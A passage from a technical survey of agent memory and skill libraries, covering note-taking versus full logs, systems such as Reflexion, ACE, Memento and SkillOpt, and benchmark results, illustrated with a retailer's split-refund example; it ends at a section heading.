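The fullest record of a session is its trajectory, which contains every message, tool call and result. For the split refund, the trajectory might be 8,000 tokens long, while the lesson fits in about 20: refund each payment method separately, up to the amount the customer paid with it. The lesson takes few tokens to load and is easy to find, but whoever writes it has to guess what later sessions will need. If the retailer later wants to know how often the payments tool rejects a first attempt, it will need the full trajectories.

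In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) argues for keeping the logs and letting the agent search them once it has a question, because the question determines what to look for. On the major memory benchmarks, an agent that searched its own event logs beat specialised memory systems, and its results improved as the models got stronger. The post appeared on the blog of Hatchery, a company that works on agents.

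theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from software work. Agents that could search the transcripts of their earlier sessions did no better than agents that couldn't, as long as both had other sources of context. The result is more persuasive because theahura's company had built a product on the idea that transcripts were valuable.

The two findings probably don't conflict. Tablan and colleagues point out that memory benchmarks mostly test whether a system can recover a fact from earlier in a long interaction. A complete log always contains that fact. A programming agent can read the code, which already reflects most decisions from earlier sessions. The refund agent is in between, because the order record shows the two payments but only the log or a note shows that the tool rejected a single refund.

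Storage is cheap, so most deployments can keep both. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a study of its Claude models, does this with four layers. 박 (2026) sets them out in a table in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a post on a Korean programming forum. The bottom layer holds the full transcripts, the second holds notes on whatever the agent thought important, the third holds pages that link the notes by topic, and the top layer is a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session.

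### Judging the outcome

Some mistakes produce an error message immediately, but others are discovered only weeks later, when a customer complains or an accountant finds a payment that should not have been made, and many are never discovered. A memory system therefore needs a rule for what counts as evidence that a session went well.

An influential early answer came from Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) in *Reflexion*, which put a judge inside a loop around a frozen model:

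1. An actor, which is the model with its tools, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. For ALFWorld it used simple rules, such as failing any run in which the agent kept repeating an action. For programming it ran tests that the model had written itself.
3. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
4. The actor tries again with the reflection in its context, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

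The agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games within 12 attempts. It solved 91% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It made no real progress on a simulated shopping site, and Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four attempts.

Reflexion retries one task and keeps at most three reflections, so it does little to help an agent serve the next customer. It also has to be allowed to fail repeatedly, which a retailer can't accept when each failure could send a customer the wrong refund. Later systems reused the step that turns a verdict on an attempt into a sentence of advice, and applied the advice to new tasks.

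The evaluator is harder to build when no test exists. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model read the trajectory and decide whether the attempt had succeeded. Its judgments were right about 73% of the time on a set of online shopping tasks, and the memories based on them still helped. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that notes collected without reliable feedback could lower accuracy on financial tasks.

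A model that judges refunds from the trajectory has only the information the agent had. If a customer invented a promise from a staff member and the agent accepted it, the judge may well accept it too and mark the refund as correct. An error from the payments tool or a correction from an employee adds information from outside the conversation.

### Learning from successes, failures or both

An agent needs to record its failures to know what to avoid, but failures alone may not show it what to do instead. After the £120 payment was rejected, the refund agent could still send everything to the gift card, pass the case to an employee, or split the refund. Only the successful second attempt showed that splitting works.

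ReasoningBank learns from both successful and failed attempts. After each task, a model writes a few memory items, each with a title, a one-line description and a short piece of advice. The items record strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. On the shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it learned from failures too. Whether failures help depends on how a system uses them. Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system that extracts routines from past runs, got slightly worse when Ouyang and colleagues added failed runs to the ones it learned from.

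Anthropic tried the reverse restriction in a study that gave models one rule at a time about what to write down. When told to record only failures, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of having a memory, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

What an agent can honestly write after a failure depends on its feedback. Tablan and colleagues restrict an agent that knows only that it failed to warnings of the form "WHEN this situation arises, do NOT take this action". It may not propose a correct action, because it has no evidence for one. An agent that succeeded, or that received the right answer afterwards, writes a rule with WHEN and THEN. For the refund, this rule would be:

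WHEN a customer paid by card and gift card and the retailer owes a full refund, THEN send each part back to the method it came from.

The first half of a rule needs the most care. Tablan and colleagues require it to include the customer's goal and some behaviour that distinguishes the case from similar ones, so that a later agent can tell whether the rule applies. The software also rejects any rule that omits an important value from the verified solution, and lists what is missing.

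### Writing during the work or afterwards

The agent could write its note as soon as the payments tool returns the error, while the details are still in its context. Waiting is risky on very long tasks because the harness may summarise the early steps before the agent writes the note, and if the session crashes, only the log remains.

In the middle of a session, the agent doesn't yet know the outcome. Straight after a refund fails, it might note that the payments tool rejects refunds above £80, which is true of this order but false in general. Two steps later it would know this. Tablan and colleagues therefore let the agent ask to save a memory during a conversation, but memories are written only in a separate turn afterwards, with the verdict on the conversation in the context.

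### Rewriting the notes or adding to them

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) keeps everything in one document that the model carries from question to question. The model answers a question with the cheatsheet in its context, then a second call, the curator, reads the answer and rewrites the cheatsheet. Neither call sees the correct answer. In another version, the system first fetches similar past questions with their answers, and the curator updates the cheatsheet before the model answers.

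The method worked best when one discovery solved a whole class of problems. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved about 10% of these puzzles without a cheatsheet. With the cheatsheet, it found early on that a short Python program could try every combination, saved the program, and solved 99%.

Rewriting the whole document each time risks what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call context collapse, because models usually shorten long texts. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the document as a 122-token summary that left out nearly all the specific advice. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

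Their own method, known as ACE, splits the work among three roles, all of which the same frozen model can play:

- The generator attempts the task and marks which existing notes helped and which misled it.
- The reflector reads the attempt and its outcome and extracts specific lessons.
- The curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries.

The notes are a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters, one for how often it helped and one for how often it did harm. Ordinary code merges the curator's changes into the list, so no model rewrites the whole document. The system periodically compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance over strong alternatives.

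For the refund agent, the curator might add one entry about splitting payments and leave the other 200 alone. An employee could review that change in a few seconds, but checking a new version of the whole document would take much longer. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar advantage of keeping memories as files. A log shows which agent and session wrote a memory, and developers can undo a change.

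### What newer models choose to write down

Reflexion and ACE specify which component writes what. Anthropic instead gave its models a folder and tested how well they managed it on their own. One test used a database task from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning across sessions. Claude answered each question in a new session and then saw the correct answer. Only the folder carried over to the next question.

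The notes became more useful from one model to the next. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. According to 机器之心, Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole loop, and most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, and warnings about traps.

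The scores are less tidy, as the figures in 박's post show.

| Model | Average score without memory | Average score with memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

The two newest models gained less from notes than Opus 5 did, so memory did not help more with each release. Without notes they scored higher than Opus 5, and with notes they scored about the same. The task may have a ceiling near 0.84, or the newer models may need the notes less.

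In a second test, the models played the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player crosses a large map and earns badges for progress. After about 10,000 steps, the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge. Fable 5 had ten files, nine of them in two folders, and had earned four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it came across, and these records soon went out of date as the game changed. At one point it started its fourth master folder and spent the next 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and tested tricks, and left out anything the screen already showed, such as the player's money. After seven failed attempts to catch one creature, for instance, it wrote down that changing the rhythm of its button presses had worked.

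Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better with the same folder, so the badges reflect more than the quality of the notes. The 17 wasted steps are more direct evidence that a large, messy memory can slow an agent down.

An agent handling refunds doesn't need to note the price, delivery date or payment methods, because the order database already contains them and a copy may later contradict the record. It should write down how the payments tool treats mixed payments, since the database doesn't explain that.

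### Reviewing the notes between sessions

An agent can write a wrong note and will then rely on it in later sessions. Anthropic's remedy is dreaming, in which a model reviews old transcripts and notes while no customer is waiting. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced it in May as a scheduled process available to customers in preview. The idea resembles earlier work by researchers at Letta, a company that makes agent memory software, and the University of California, Berkeley, who had models reorganise their context while idle between interactions.

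In the Pokémon experiment, for example, a wrong note misled Claude. The player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Claude recorded that a building it used as a landmark was on the east side, when it was on the west. On leaving the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, noted the crossing as finished, and fell down a one-way slope that led back to where it had come from.

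Anthropic then continued the game in two runs. In one, the wrong note stayed in the folder, and Claude fell back to the earlier route three times, retreated to a previous town and never reached the next city. In the other, a dreaming session first compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. Claude then walked back to the mountain and got through to the city.

This is one error in one game, so it shows that a review can repair a note but not how often it will. The repair was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcript to check the note against.

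Kumar argues that dreaming is not worthwhile, because on strong models it added nothing to what the agent got from searching its logs. That may well be true for questions about the past. But the Pokémon agent acted on its notes at every turn and had no reason to suspect that one of them was wrong, so it would not have thought to search the log.

Dreaming can also build new structures. Anthropic took about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought, and had Opus 5 agents write a wiki about them over 128 sessions. The wiki's pages cover different subjects and link to each other and to other notes. The researchers then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of the grading criteria each answer met.

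| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions of dreaming | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search over the files alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

The wiki alone scored lower than ordinary search, even after 128 sessions. The wiki and search together scored 8 points higher than search alone and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The test had only 25 questions, so the gap could shrink on a second set. The token savings also have to offset the tokens used in the sessions that built the wiki.

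The wiki helped more when an answer drew on several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required facts from several files, the agent met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single document usually held each answer, the wiki made no clear difference. For one set of ten documents totalling 115 KB, Claude wrote a 203 KB wiki, which was longer than the documents it was meant to summarize.

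Summarising can also lose important details. In a test with contracts, several agents overwrote each other's work in a shared table of terms. A report based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Lorica (2026) notes in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that a rebuilt version, with one page per contract and the terms quoted word for word, covered all 57.

A wiki would help a retailer little with the split refund, since one short note contains the answer. A wiki might help with a recalled tablet that a customer bought on sale with a gift card, because the agent has to combine the recall notice, the sale conditions and the payments rule.

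### Choosing which memory to load

Once the store has more than a few entries, the agent can't load all of them. The retrieval formula in *Memento-Skills* comes from an earlier system with the same first author. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, write it for a store M of past cases:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c), summed over all cases c in M

Each case c records a situation, what the agent did, and a reward r, which is 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. As before, μ is the retrieval rule and p_LLM is the frozen model's policy. Since p_LLM is fixed, the agent can improve only by adding better cases to M or by improving μ.

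The simple choice for μ is similarity. A text encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the new request and every old one, and the system loads the old cases whose numbers are closest to the new request's. This assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. That can be false for refunds, because the wording of a request mostly reflects the product and the fault, while the correct payment depends on how the customer paid.

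In an invented example, a customer returns a faulty £150 tablet, having paid £90 by card and £60 by gift card, and the agent's memory store holds three cases.

| Stored case | What the agent did | Similarity to the new request | Chance of a correct refund with this case loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty headphones, card and gift card | Split the refund (worked) | 0.71 | 95% |
| B: faulty £150 tablet, card only | Sent £150 to the card (worked) | 0.92 | 20% |
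| C: unwanted phone case, card and gift card | Sent everything to the card (rejected) | 0.64 | 70% |

When there is room for only one case, similarity search loads B, which is about the same product at the same price. The model copies what worked there, tries to send £150 to the card, and gets the refund right only 20% of the time. Case C would have been far more useful, even though the agent failed in it, because it shows the tool rejecting a single payment.

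Memento can learn a better rule from outcomes. It trains a small neural network, Q, to estimate the probability that case c will lead to success in situation s. Whenever the agent has used a case and learned the result, the system adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = −r · log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) · log(1 − Q(s, c))

If the agent loads case B and the refund fails, r is 0 and only the second term counts. An estimate of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and an estimate of 0.2 gives 0.22, so training lowers the estimate for B. Training changes only the weights of Q, which has two layers. It doesn't use the language model's weights, so the system could run the same procedure on a rented model.

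The network also has to handle requests it has never seen. It can because its input is the encoder's numbers, so what it learned about one mixed payment can affect its estimates for others. It needs many outcomes to do this, and with only a handful of refunds its estimates would be close to guesses.

Zhou and colleagues then derive the best selection rule from the estimates:

μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′) / α), summed over all cases c′ in M

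The constant α (alpha) controls how much the system experiments. With a large α, the system is almost equally likely to select any case, and with a very small one it nearly always selects the case with the highest estimate. Before training, the estimates for A, B and C are equal, so the system selects each with a probability of one third, and the agent gets the refund right with probability (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.70) / 3, or about 62%.

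After enough training, the estimates approach the true chances in the last column of the table. With α at 0.2, the rule selects A 76% of the time, B 2% and C 22%. The probability of a correct refund is then 0.76 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.22 × 0.70, or about 88%. Always loading A would raise this to 95%, so the agent gives up about 7 percentage points to keep testing the alternatives.

In operation, Memento loads the K cases with the highest estimates instead of sampling, which makes its choices easier to follow. However, a useful case with an unlucky first result might not be loaded again. Zhou and colleagues found that case memory raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those that produced the stored cases. Memento also beat several systems with trained weights on question answering, but it ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini while those systems used a much smaller model, so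 the comparison is weak evidence of memory's benefit.

Loading more cases doesn't reliably help. The ReasoningBank agent succeeded on 39.0% of the shopping tasks with no memories, 49.7% with one and 44.4% with four. Zhou and colleagues cite a problem called swamping from earlier research on reasoning from cases, in which a store grows so large that the effort of searching it outweighs the benefit of the cases.

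A system can also learn from outcomes without training a network. For every stored fact, Xu and Wang count the tasks in which the agent had it in context (n) and how many of those tasks succeeded (h). The fact's score, (h + 1) / (n + 2), affects how high the fact ranks in later searches. A new fact starts at 0.5, and one that was present in eight tasks, six of them successful, scores 0.7.

The score measures how tasks turned out when the fact was loaded, not whether the fact is true. A correct note about lost parcels would score poorly if the system kept loading it for gift-card refunds, and the system would be right to rank it lower. The score also gives every loaded fact equal credit, as Xu and Wang acknowledge, so a useless note can score well if the system regularly loads it with a good one.

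### Getting the agent to use what it has

Notes help only if the agent reads them. In Anthropic's database test, Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. Prompting Sonnet 4.6 to read the files and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Lorica reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an older model, presumably this one. Stronger models did well when simply told that a memory folder existed.

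The harness can load notes itself at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to know that there is anything to search for. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of MEMORY.md, which works as an index to the other notes. But the loaded text takes up room in every session, and a mistake in it reaches every customer. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model also follows long instruction files less faithfully. Automatic loading can miss things too. In Continual-ARC, a puzzle benchmark, one agent framework had stored the right rules but often failed to show them to the agent.

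Tablan and colleagues leave the search to the agent but remind it when to search. They attach a reminder to the customer's first message to search memory before responding, and to search again if the situation changes. Before any important action, the agent has to reread the verified rules it found and either follow them or explain why they don't apply. An agent with the split-payment rule in its context can still make a mistake, for instance if the retailer has agreed to refund only half the price. Having to explain makes the agent more likely to notice that the case is different.

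### Learning from a verdict or from the right answer

*Learning on the Job* tests the complete cycle on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent talks to a customer, played by another model, and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Its instructions don't include the rules or the available tools, so it has to find both in about 700 policy documents.

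Tablan and colleagues tested three agents on 97 tasks, running each task four times. Two of the agents could use anything they had saved earlier, and they differed only in the feedback they received after each conversation. The third, a static-retrieval baseline, could search the same 700 documents but saved nothing. This table gives the results for Mistral Large, an open-weight model.

| Feedback after each conversation | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once, of the 84 that the baseline never solved |
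|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.4% | 0 |
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 10.3% | 5 |
| The same, and after a failure the correct sequence of actions | 17.0% | 22 |

The agent in the last row achieved the headline result, a success rate 2.6 times the baseline's. After every failure, it received the correct actions and a list of how its own actions differed from them. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times the baseline's. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with the full corrections, also a factor of about 1.6.

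One objection is that the agent received the answers and then took the same test again. Tablan and colleagues reply that it stored rules about situations, and that the simulated customer behaved a little differently in every conversation. This is a fair answer, at least for repeated situations, which are common in retail.

The results provide no evidence that the lessons helped with new tasks. The agent attempted every task once before retrying any, so by the end of the first round its store held lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet in that round the three agents solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is responsible, because each task depends on its own rule.

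Even the agent with full corrections, which had received the correct actions for every earlier failure, solved only 23 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round. Some of the remaining failures may be retrieval errors, and in others the agent may have found the rule and misapplied it. It was also less consistent. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent that received only verdicts. Each version of the experiment ran only once, so a second run might change these numbers.

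The agent in this experiment always received correct feedback. A retailer can get similar feedback when an employee takes over a refund that the agent got wrong, because the employee's actions show what the agent should have done. But employees mostly see the cases that customers complain about, and customers usually don't report refunds they weren't owed. A memory built from these corrections would mostly cover refunds that were too small, so it would gradually make the agent more generous.

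## Building, testing and improving a library of skills

A saved note usually holds one lesson, such as how to refund an order paid for in two ways. A skill keeps a whole procedure in one place, where an employee can read and edit it. For example, refunding a faulty tablet takes several steps in the right order, because the retailer wants to know whether the maker has recalled the tablet before anyone mails it.

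### What a skill contains

Anthropic introduced its Agent Skills format in October 2025. A skill in this format is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md. The top of the file gives the skill's name and a short description, and the body below it contains the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run and reference files for it to read. A skill for faulty electronics such as the tablet might look like this:

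```
---
name: faulty-electronics-refund
description: Use when a customer wants a refund for an electronic
  product that is broken or has stopped working. Not for unwanted
  items or lost parcels.
---
1. Ask for the serial number. It is on the product, not the box.
2. Run scripts/check_recall.py with the serial number. If the maker
   has recalled the product, ask the customer to stop using it and
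   pass the case to the safety team.
3. Run scripts/make_label.py to create a prepaid return label.
4. Refund each payment method separately, up to the amount the
   customer paid with it.
5. Look up the order again and check that the refunds add up.
```

If the customer cannot find the serial number, pass the case to an
employee. For returns from abroad, read references/overseas.md.
```

Step 4 is the lesson from the saved note. The recall check is a script because a program compares serial numbers the same way every time, whereas a model might misread a digit. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills with retrieved documents, which supply facts but no procedure.

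### Loading skills in stages

At the start of a session, the harness puts only the name and description of each skill into the context. If a request seems to match a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md, which adds the body to the context. The agent opens the reference files only when it needs them, so it doesn't load the file on overseas returns for most customers. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this design, known as progressive disclosure, in *Skill∞* and point out that a skill has no effect until the agent opens it.

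Suppose the retailer has 40 skills, each with a 50-token description and a 1,200-token body, about the median length Li and colleagues found among public skills. Loading all of them in full would add 50,000 tokens to every call, or 20 cents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Loading only the 40 descriptions and one body would add 3,200 tokens, or about 1.3 cents.

For notes, the retrieval rule μ in the *Memento-Skills* formula was a similarity search or a small trained network. For skills, the frozen model chooses which one to open by reading their descriptions, so an employee can change μ by editing one sentence. If the description above were only "helps with refunds", the agent would probably also open the skill when a customer reports a lost parcel, and ask that customer for a serial number.

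*SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) tests skill descriptions for this problem. It collects the phrases about when to use a skill and when not to, then uses a text encoder to measure how far apart they are. If an excluded case is very close to an included one, the description needs sharper wording.

### From verified programs to written procedures

Agents kept libraries of procedures before this format existed. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft. The model wrote a short program for each goal, such as making a particular tool, and revised it after errors. The system added a program to the library only after checking that it had achieved its goal. For a new goal, the system fetched programs with similar descriptions, and new programs could call old ones.

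Gautam and colleagues note that Voyager relied on signals from its environment that open-ended work does not provide. A Minecraft player's inventory shows whether the tool exists, but nothing in the retailer's database shows whether a refund was right.

A SKILL.md file, by contrast, doesn't have to pass any check before an agent uses it, which makes skills easy to write and share. According to O'Reilly's *Agent skills work*, Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and Microsoft adopted it in two of its programming products within weeks. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced stable support for skills in its framework for building agents in Python. However, tools and permissions stay with the software that runs the agent, as Griffiths (2026) explains in *Build once, run on any agent*. If the retailer moved its refund skill to a new harness, it would still have to connect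 the payments tool.

Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026. They scored skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average score was 6.2 out of 12.

### How much good skills help

SkillsBench measures the effect of skills by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and office work. Each task comes with data, one or more human-written skills, and automatic tests. The tests are ordinary code, so no model judges the results.

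A skill written for one specific task could contain the answer. To prevent this, Li and colleagues required contributors to draw on existing expertise for a whole class of problems, and rejected skills that included a task's expected outputs, file names or special numbers. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find them through their descriptions.

The evaluation covered 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

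A gain in points is hard to compare between a strong agent and a weak one, because the strong agent has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, g, which is the share of the remaining room that the skills filled:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

Here are four of the 18 combinations, all using OpenHands, an open-source harness.

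| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 pp | 32.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 pp | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 pp | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 pp | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 gained one point less than MiniMax M2.7, but it gained about a third of the 48.5 points it had left to gain, while MiniMax gained about a fifth of its remaining 81.9. The average g across all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

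Normalised gain (g) is misleading for losses. An agent that falls from 90% to 80% has a g of −100%, while one that falls from 20% to 10% has a g of −12.5%, although both lost ten points. Li and colleagues therefore read g alongside the difference in percentage points.

The gain from skills also depended on the harness. With the same skill files, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate rose from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code and from 42.1% to 53.1% in OpenHands, so the gain was about seven points larger in Claude Code.

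A company that adds ordinary skills to ordinary work should probably expect a gain of less than 16.6 points, because Li and colleagues excluded tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and took their skills from the top quarter by quality. They also had no control condition with the same amount of irrelevant text, though irrelevant text seems unlikely to produce gains this large.

### Where skills help and where they hurt

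Skills helped most in natural science, where performance rose 28.8 points, from 42.0% to 70.8%. They helped least in mathematics and operations research, where it rose 9.7 points, from 45.7% to 55.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training, which covered a lot of mathematics but much less about specialised laboratory and field procedures.

One task was to use American streamflow records to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents invented thresholds or fitted the wrong curve to the data, and they passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the curve that the US Geological Survey uses, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the exact function calls. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The retailer's recall check is similar, since general knowledge would not lead a model to the retailer's own script.

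On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, by 7.4 points at worst. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on these tasks and found three patterns:

- The skill led the agent into a heavy procedure when a simpler one would have passed.
- A general recipe replaced a better approach that the model would have used unprompted.
- The skill required specialised software that the agent could not fix when it failed.

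They recommend that a skill state where it applies and include a simple alternative. The refund skill, for example, excludes unwanted items and sends customers without a serial number to an employee.

Short skills did better than long ones. The table below groups the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files, with g calculated from each group's average pass rates.

| Length of the instructions | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain | g |
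|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 pp | 30% |
| Standard | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 pp | 27% |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 pp | 24% |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 pp | 1% |

Agents gained 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and 19.0 on tasks with two or three, but only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Li and colleagues suspect that extra material gives the agent more work or conflicting advice.

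These groups contain different tasks, so the comparison can't prove that shortening a skill would improve it. Some tasks may need long instructions and also be harder to help with. The group with the longest skills has only five tasks, and its result could easily change with a few more.

### Skills that a model writes without testing them

Writing skills by hand takes expert time, while a model can produce a fluent SKILL.md in a minute. Li and colleagues tested whether model-written skills were good enough. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it. It used an Anthropic guide to skill writing and was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

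| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with none. To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small set of runs, most of which they chose because the results differed sharply between conditions.

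In 10 of 12 runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't open or mention the skills. Unopened skills can't lower a score by themselves, so something else must also have contributed to the drop in those two harnesses.

In Claude Code, writing skills interfered with completing tasks. One agent was supposed to export a 3D model. While writing its skill, it produced a correct export but saved the file in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent delivered anything.

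When agents did use their skills, they could repeat mistakes written into them. For a task on the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote in its skill that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The next agent ran the script without question and got an answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimetres. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example, but it still shows how one agent can write down an untested assumption that another follows as an instruction.

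The clearest success was no better evidence of learning, because the skill listed the exact faulty components of one web page and the items the tests would check. It would have been useless for the next page.

*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. When a model wrote a skill before anyone had attempted the task, GPT-5.5 solved 90 tasks instead of 88, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90 instead of 85, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 71 instead of 73.

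An average effect close to zero can include large gains and large losses. In an experiment in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote one skill per benchmark from a general description of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 then used it. GPT-5.4's score rose from 77.6% to 90.4% on questions about scanned documents, but fell from 50.0% to 20.4% on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about office documents. Presumably both skills looked sensible, and only testing could show which one helped.

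### SkillOpt's acceptance test

SkillOpt, which researchers at Microsoft and three Chinese universities presented in May 2026, improves a skill by running it. Yang and colleagues borrow the method from neural network training, but they change the text of the skill and leave the weights alone. The loop works as follows:

1. The frozen model attempts a batch of practice tasks, 40 by default, with the current skill in its context. The harness scores each attempt between 0 and 1.
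2. Another model, the optimiser, reads the failed and successful attempts in separate groups of about eight, and proposes small edits that add, delete or replace text.
3. The optimiser merges similar proposals, ranks them and applies only the best few. The limit is four at first and later falls to two.
4. The frozen model attempts a separate set of tasks, the selection set, with the edited skill.
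5. If the average score on the selection set is strictly higher than the current skill's score, the edited version replaces the current one. Otherwise the system rejects it and records what it tried and how far the score fell, so that the optimiser can avoid the same mistake.

The final results come from test tasks that the system doesn't use in any of these steps. Reading attempts in groups helps because a single failure tends to produce a narrow fix, while several failures can reveal a common cause. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five methods of improving skills, the software applies an edit to existing text only if it matches exactly one passage in the skill.

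For the retailer, the selection set could be 50 past refunds whose correct outcomes employees have confirmed. Suppose the agent gets 38 right with the current skill. After seeing several rejected payments, an optimiser proposes the rule about refunding each payment method separately. The agent then gets 43 right, so the system keeps the edit. Next, the optimiser proposes another plausible edit, asking every customer for a photo of the fault. The agent still gets 43 right, and the system rejects the edit because a tie doesn't count as an improvement.

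The table gives GPT-5.5's scores on four of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No skill | Skill written once by a model | Human-written skill | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions) | 77.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8% | 43.2% | 72.9% | 80.7% |
| OfficeQA | 33.1% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 66.9% |

SkillOpt had the best score or tied for it in all 52 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The skills it produced are short, with a median of about 920 tokens and between one and four accepted edits per skill, according to Microsoft's own summary, *SkillOpt*. The whole gain on OfficeQA came from one edit.

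Yang and colleagues tested the loop with parts switched off. The SpreadsheetBench score fell from 77.5% to 75.7% without the limit on edits, and to 72.9% without the record of rejected edits. After each pass through the practice tasks, the optimiser also does a slower review, comparing how the same tasks went under the old and new versions of the skill and writing longer-term advice. Removing this review and the optimiser's private notes had the largest effect, cutting the SpreadsheetBench score to 55.0%, though SearchQA barely changed.

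All these experiments kept the acceptance test, so they don't isolate its effect. The best evidence that the test helps is indirect. Trace2Skill, a rival method that turns past attempts into a skill without checking the result on separate tasks, reached 49.6% on SpreadsheetBench. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the acceptance test may account for only part of the gap in scores.

### How easily luck passes the test

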